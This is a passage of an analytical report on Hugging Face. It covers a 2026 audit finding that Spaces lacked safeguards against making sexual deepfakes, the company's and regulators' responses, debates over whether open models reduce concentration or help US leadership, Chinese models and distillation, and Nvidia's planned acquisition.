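### Sexual deepfakes on Spaces

An outside audit in July 2026 tested Hugging Face's safeguards where the company had the most control. Spaces run on Hugging Face's own servers, so the company can shut one down without recalling anything. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), of AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, examined whether people could use Spaces to make sexual images of others without consent.

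A review used the language model GLM-5.2 to read the source code of Spaces that produced images or video. These came from the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, collected on 25 June. The sample was nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3% showed any check on the output, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. The few Spaces with a check mostly used the Stable Diffusion filter that Delangue had recommended three years earlier.

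Next they tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces. They uploaded an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and used a six-word prompt to ask each model for a topless version, without trying to trick it. Seven of the nine complied. According to WIRED, most of these models were presented as general image editors, so even an accurate description of their purpose would not have warned a moderator.

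To find out what people wanted from such tools, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up decoy Spaces that recorded requests and returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. An AI model classed 73% of them as sexual. Of those, 83% were requests to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of these people were women. The model classed 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, as targeting a minor. A working tool that fulfilled them would have produced AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

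The code review and the model tests are strong evidence that safeguards were missing. The decoy figures need more careful interpretation. To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so they could count submissions but not people. A few persistent users could have sent many of the submissions. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. They checked only a sample of the classifier's decisions by hand, and they left gated and private Spaces out of the study.

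The audit still supports part of Delangue's case, although openness didn't make anyone fix the fault. It helped Bouchaud and Semenzin find the fault as outsiders, because they could read the code that developers had published for hundreds of applications. They could not have read the code of a closed service.

### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face's policy already banned sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. The company had also received earlier warnings. In July 2025 its head of communications asked people to report violations, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, but did not say whether the company was looking for them itself. Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models that Transformer identified.

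Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue on 30 July 2026, two days after the audit came out. She asked how Hugging Face reviewed a Space before it went public, how many Spaces it had found that could make such images, and how many it had removed. She wanted answers by 20 August. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children had referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

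By the time Hassan wrote, Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers used and said it was working on the problem. It had also said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible, and Hassan asked whether the company had tried.

Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, answered in August with a prototype that sends a test picture to a Space and checks whether the result is sexual and still shows the same face. The face check separates sexual images of an identifiable person from other sexual content. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces, 83% used Gradio, a toolkit owned by Hugging Face since 2021 that lets other software operate an application automatically. The prototype found several Spaces that could undress people in pictures.

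This shows that Hugging Face had another option, but it doesn't refute the company's statement, because testing an application is different from scanning everything its users do. The method would miss some Spaces, including those that produce celebrity images without an uploaded picture, and Hugging Face would have to repeat the test whenever a developer changed the code. It would still catch the simple failures that the audit found.

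Stricter moderation by one host can also push material to another. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, Civitai, a rival site, promised in 2025 to remove all deepfake models of identifiable people, including the 35,000 in an Oxford study. Users then moved some of Civitai's models to Hugging Face, where the news site 404 Media found about 5,000 that could depict real people. But *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traced a disproportionate share of sexual AI video to a few models, whose variants spread mainly through a small number of sites. If those sites enforced similar rules, the models would be harder to get, though existing copies would remain.

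In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems designed to make such images and on those without reasonable safeguards against them, due to apply from 2 December. Bouchaud and Semenzin said the ban targets the companies that develop the systems and the people who use them to make the images, which leaves it unclear how much responsibility falls on a host like Hugging Face.

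## Whether openness prevents concentration and keeps the United States ahead

Delangue gave the committee two economic reasons to favour openness. He said it would stop a few companies from controlling AI and keep the United States ahead of other countries. These aims can conflict. A free Chinese model gives an American start-up an alternative to OpenAI, which reduces concentration, but it may also help China overtake the United States.

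### The case against concentration

In his written testimony, Delangue said that "a few high-resource organizations" dominated AI and gave outsiders little or no access to their new systems, even those based on open research. He wanted many people to apply AI to useful tasks, rather than a select few making the most capable models even more capable. In his spoken testimony, he added that openness would give universities, non-profits and policymakers a way to "counterbalance the power of big private companies".

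Farshchi, the venture capitalist whose firm had a stake in Hugging Face, said so few companies could compete because training the most advanced models cost more than $100 million and start-ups had to get the computing power from Google, Amazon or Microsoft. He said Google and Microsoft were investing in start-ups on condition that the start-ups spent the money only on the investor's computing, and gave Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example. He warned of a concentration of resources like Standard Oil's.

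Standard Oil got cheaper rates from the railways that its competitors also needed, so the comparison is reasonable. But Farshchi probably overstated the conditions. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agreements required the AI companies to spend a large portion, but not all, of the investment on their partner's cloud services. Anthropic could take money from two rival cloud companies and use the services of both.

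Farshchi's example of a challenger was MosaicML, another company in his firm's portfolio. It gave customers the whole model, so they could keep their data private, whereas OpenAI's customers had to send their data to OpenAI. Four days after the hearing, the software company Databricks agreed to buy MosaicML for $1.3 billion. MosaicML's released models remained available, but the company was no longer an independent competitor.

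### Computing power

Lofgren asked whether government could still build enough computing power for universities and smaller companies to compete. She said that three companies had nearly all of it and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested catching up might be impossible. Farshchi thought it was possible because the three companies had built their data centres for other purposes, and machines designed only to train language models could do the job more efficiently. He compared the effort to wartime production.

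His answer covered the design of the machines but not their cost. The large companies could also buy specialised chips and had more money to spend on them.

Valerie Foushee asked Delangue and Farshchi what smaller companies needed. Delangue said they needed good data, skilled people and access to AI systems as well as computing power. He cited a study by Murdick's research centre at Georgetown, probably its survey of AI researchers from that April, in which more of them named a shortage of talent than a shortage of computing as their main constraint. Delangue's examples were a marble cutter who used AI to identify materials and a print shop that used it to design T-shirts. Farshchi added that companies didn't know which data they could legally train on, and that the government could help by supplying some data.

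Delangue's argument works best for a business like the print shop. It doesn't need $100 million, because someone else has already paid to train the model. It can run the model on its own computer or on one rented from any cloud company, and it can switch suppliers if one raises its prices.

But the print shop still depends on whoever trained the model. Its current copy will keep working, but the shop can't make the next version, and the developer may decide not to release one. Meta released the weights of OPT and several generations of Llama, but by September 2026 *It's official* (Nusca, 2026) was listing the company among the "closed-source AI heavyweights".

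Open models reduce concentration among the companies that use and adapt AI much more than among those that train the largest models. They do little to reduce concentration among chipmakers, because people also need chips to run open models.

Companies also have to choose open models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that open models accounted for only about 11% of American companies' language-model use, down from 19% a year earlier. Today's strongest open models came out after that estimate, so the share may have risen.

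### The National AI Research Resource

Delangue and Farshchi both asked Congress to fund the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed shared computing programme for researchers. Delangue also wanted it to include access to AI systems, and he wanted support for small businesses doing research in the public interest. Farshchi hoped the NAIRR would bring business to competitors of the three big cloud companies.

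A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years, or about $430 million a year. That would pay for roughly four training runs a year at Farshchi's price. The money could have supported many academic projects, but it would not have let universities keep up with the largest companies.

The National Science Foundation started a NAIRR pilot in January 2024, which has since supported hundreds of projects. Hugging Face joined as a partner, as did Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the companies whose power Farshchi wanted NAIRR to offset. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software. Donations like these help researchers, but they also make a public programme depend on the dominant suppliers.

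Congress was slower to act. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired much of the hearing, co-sponsored a bill in July 2023 to make NAIRR permanent. The science committee approved it in September 2024, but that Congress ended without passing it, and Obernolte reintroduced it in 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported a "lean and sustainable" version. The National Science Foundation then invited bids to run an operations centre that would coordinate the programme, for up to $35 million over five years. Most of the computing would still come from existing federal machines and company donations.

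### Lieu's challenge

Ted Lieu said he generally supported open source, but he asked how America could lead "if it's all open source where our peer competitors simply copy it".

Delangue replied that open science and open source were the reason America led, and that its lead had shrunk in recent years as the field became less open. When Lieu pointed out that patents stop people from copying inventions, Delangue said most commercial AI was built on published papers. His example was the transformer, the T in ChatGPT.

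Lieu said he was fine with open research but doubted that companies should give away their finished products. He described an immigrant chief executive in his district who was developing a chip said to be 50,000 times faster. He argued that such people come to the United States partly because its laws protect their work from copying. If AI companies had to make everything open source, he added, "I don't even know how they monetize that". He then changed the subject, so Delangue had no chance to answer at the hearing.

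The transformer example doesn't answer Lieu's point, because it involves open research, which he had already accepted. Google had also patented the design it published, and a published design saves a competitor much less work than a finished model.

"Attention Is All You Need", which Google published in 2017, helped OpenAI, another American company. A country can therefore benefit from openness even when the company that pays for the research loses an advantage. At the time, the companies best able to exploit a published idea were mostly in the United States, so publication favoured American firms. Publishing is riskier when Chinese companies can exploit the work just as quickly.

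Lieu assumed in his question that the government might require companies to open their models. Delangue wanted the government only to encourage openness, so a company that expected to lose money by releasing a model could still keep it closed.

Some companies do make money from openness. Hugging Face gave most of its service away and still had revenue of roughly $150 million a year by August 2026, when it said it was nearing profitability, according to Fortune (2026). Others release models to increase demand for something else they sell, as Nvidia does with models that run on its chips. These examples partly answer Lieu, but they also weaken the case that openness prevents concentration, because the companies best able to give away an expensive model are those already making large profits elsewhere.

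### Smaller models

Lieu had begun by asking whether large language models could ever make money, given how much they cost to train and run. He cited an estimate that OpenAI had lost more than $500 million the previous year. Farshchi said he didn't know OpenAI's plans. Delangue answered that companies were mostly using smaller, specialised models, which were cheaper and used less energy. He gave the example of a bank's customer-service chatbot, which doesn't need to explain the meaning of life. He expected the future of AI to lie in these smaller models more than in "one large language model to rule them all".

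If Delangue was right, the $100 million training runs would matter less, because many companies could afford to build what they needed. People have made a great variety of models, with millions now on Hugging Face, but that count doesn't measure how much the models are used, and many may have few users.

Even if the forecast came true, companies would also still depend on large developers. A company usually makes a specialised model by training a general one further on its own examples, and the quality of the result depends partly on the general model. Small models may be enough for the bank, but they do little to help a country lead in the most capable AI, which was what Lieu had asked about.

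### Chinese open models

Murdick told the committee that China's leaders did not seem to see deploying large language models as a priority, because they feared losing control of the models' output. That judgement now looks wrong, since Chinese developers' models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. In Raschka's December comparison, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

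The download figure is a weak measure of use. Software often downloads the same model repeatedly, and a small model that someone tries once can count as much as a large one that a business relies on. The figure also excludes people who use a model through another company's service. Still, a share that large means many developers are choosing Chinese models, and some will build products and tools around them.

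These figures partly support what Delangue told Lieu. American companies kept their best models closed, and Chinese companies took the lead in open ones. But the best closed models are still American, so the United States has not lost its lead in capability by keeping them closed. The evidence also doesn't show that more openness would have widened that lead, since Chinese companies might have learned more from the released models and caught up sooner.

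Chinese models have helped with Delangue's other aim, preventing concentration. They give companies a cheap alternative to American services, and anyone who has the weights can run them without sending data to China. An American start-up that builds on Kimi has more suppliers to choose from, even though Kimi's success counts against American leadership.

### Copying closed models

Keeping a model closed doesn't fully prevent copying. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on its answers. This requires access to the strong model's service but not its weights.

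On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

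The dispute matters to Lieu's question because it concerns closed models. If the American official is right, Chinese companies copied much of what American companies had tried to protect. If the other two are right, Chinese developers made up much of the gap through their own work, and American secrecy could not have stopped that either. Secrecy does make copying slower and more expensive, because a closed developer can at least look for suspicious accounts and block them, which a company can't do once it has released the weights.

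### American policy on open models

The federal government has mostly sided with Delangue. In July 2024, after a consultation on open weights to which Hugging Face had responded, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and called for supporting open models, partly because they could become global standards. It left developers to decide whether to release a model.

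Chinese progress has put that policy under pressure. By August 2026, Fortune was reporting fears that officials in Washington would restrict open models. SiliconANGLE reported that Delangue and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had signed an open letter, backed by more than 20 organisations, defending open weights as good for American leadership. When Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face that September, it warned that limits on open-source AI or on models from China could hurt the business, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*.

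Murdick had given the committee an example of how such limits can backfire. American export rules once kept satellite makers from dealing with China, so European and Japanese companies developed satellites without the restricted American parts and took some of the market. Limits on American open models could have a similar effect if developers abroad switched to Chinese ones. Limits on using Chinese models inside the United States would instead protect American developers from competition, but would take a cheap option away from the small companies Delangue wanted to help.

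### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Delangue has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI", according to HotHardware's *It's Official*. In 2025 Hugging Face reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia because it didn't want a single dominant investor. In January 2026 Hugging Face executives still described neutrality as the source of the company's strength in open models, Gizmodo reported. Delangue then approached Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about selling the company. Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion, of which about $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion would be used to retain employees.

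On a call with reporters, Delangue argued that selling Hugging Face to Nvidia would spread power, which he said now lies mostly with companies that offer closed models through their own services. He said Nvidia's support for open models would allow "some healthy competition", according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. SiliconANGLE reported that he also called an open hub "structurally, by definition, a de-concentration platform".

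He has a point about models, because Nvidia could pay for better hosting and testing, which would make open models a stronger alternative to OpenAI's. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to do so. Large customers such as Microsoft and Amazon are developing their own chips, and Nusca reported that Nvidia sees open-weight models as an important source of future revenue.

But that same reason is a problem for his argument. Nvidia already dominates AI chips, and it would own the main place where developers find models to run on them. The sale could reduce concentration among model developers but increase it in the rest of the industry. Delangue's defence addresses only the first effect.

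Huang promised that Hugging Face would support every model builder, several cloud companies and competing chips, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware. According to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia included three of these promises in a filing with the US securities regulator, but left out the one about not requiring its hardware. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, said the company had an incentive to stay neutral because developers would keep using the site only if they trusted it.

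That incentive is real, since *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) called neutrality a big reason for the site's popularity, but it does less to deter small changes. Nvidia could keep all its promises and still make its own chips the default or offer new features on them first. *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (Axios, 2026) named this kind of steering as the thing to watch.

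The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt its rivals, Stan reported, citing Reuters. The questions accompany a years-long investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. 鲍 reported in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials are also examining whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip company whose technology Nvidia had licensed. If Nvidia did that, its promises about Hugging Face would deserve less trust, but the investigation is not evidence that it did.

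方 (2026) reported in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* that by 29 October the department had not publicly challenged the purchase or made a "second request", the demand for detailed information that begins an in-depth merger review. Huang left his post as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned on 1 December. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported Delangue as saying that the upheaval had not derailed the sale. Regulators still have to clear it.
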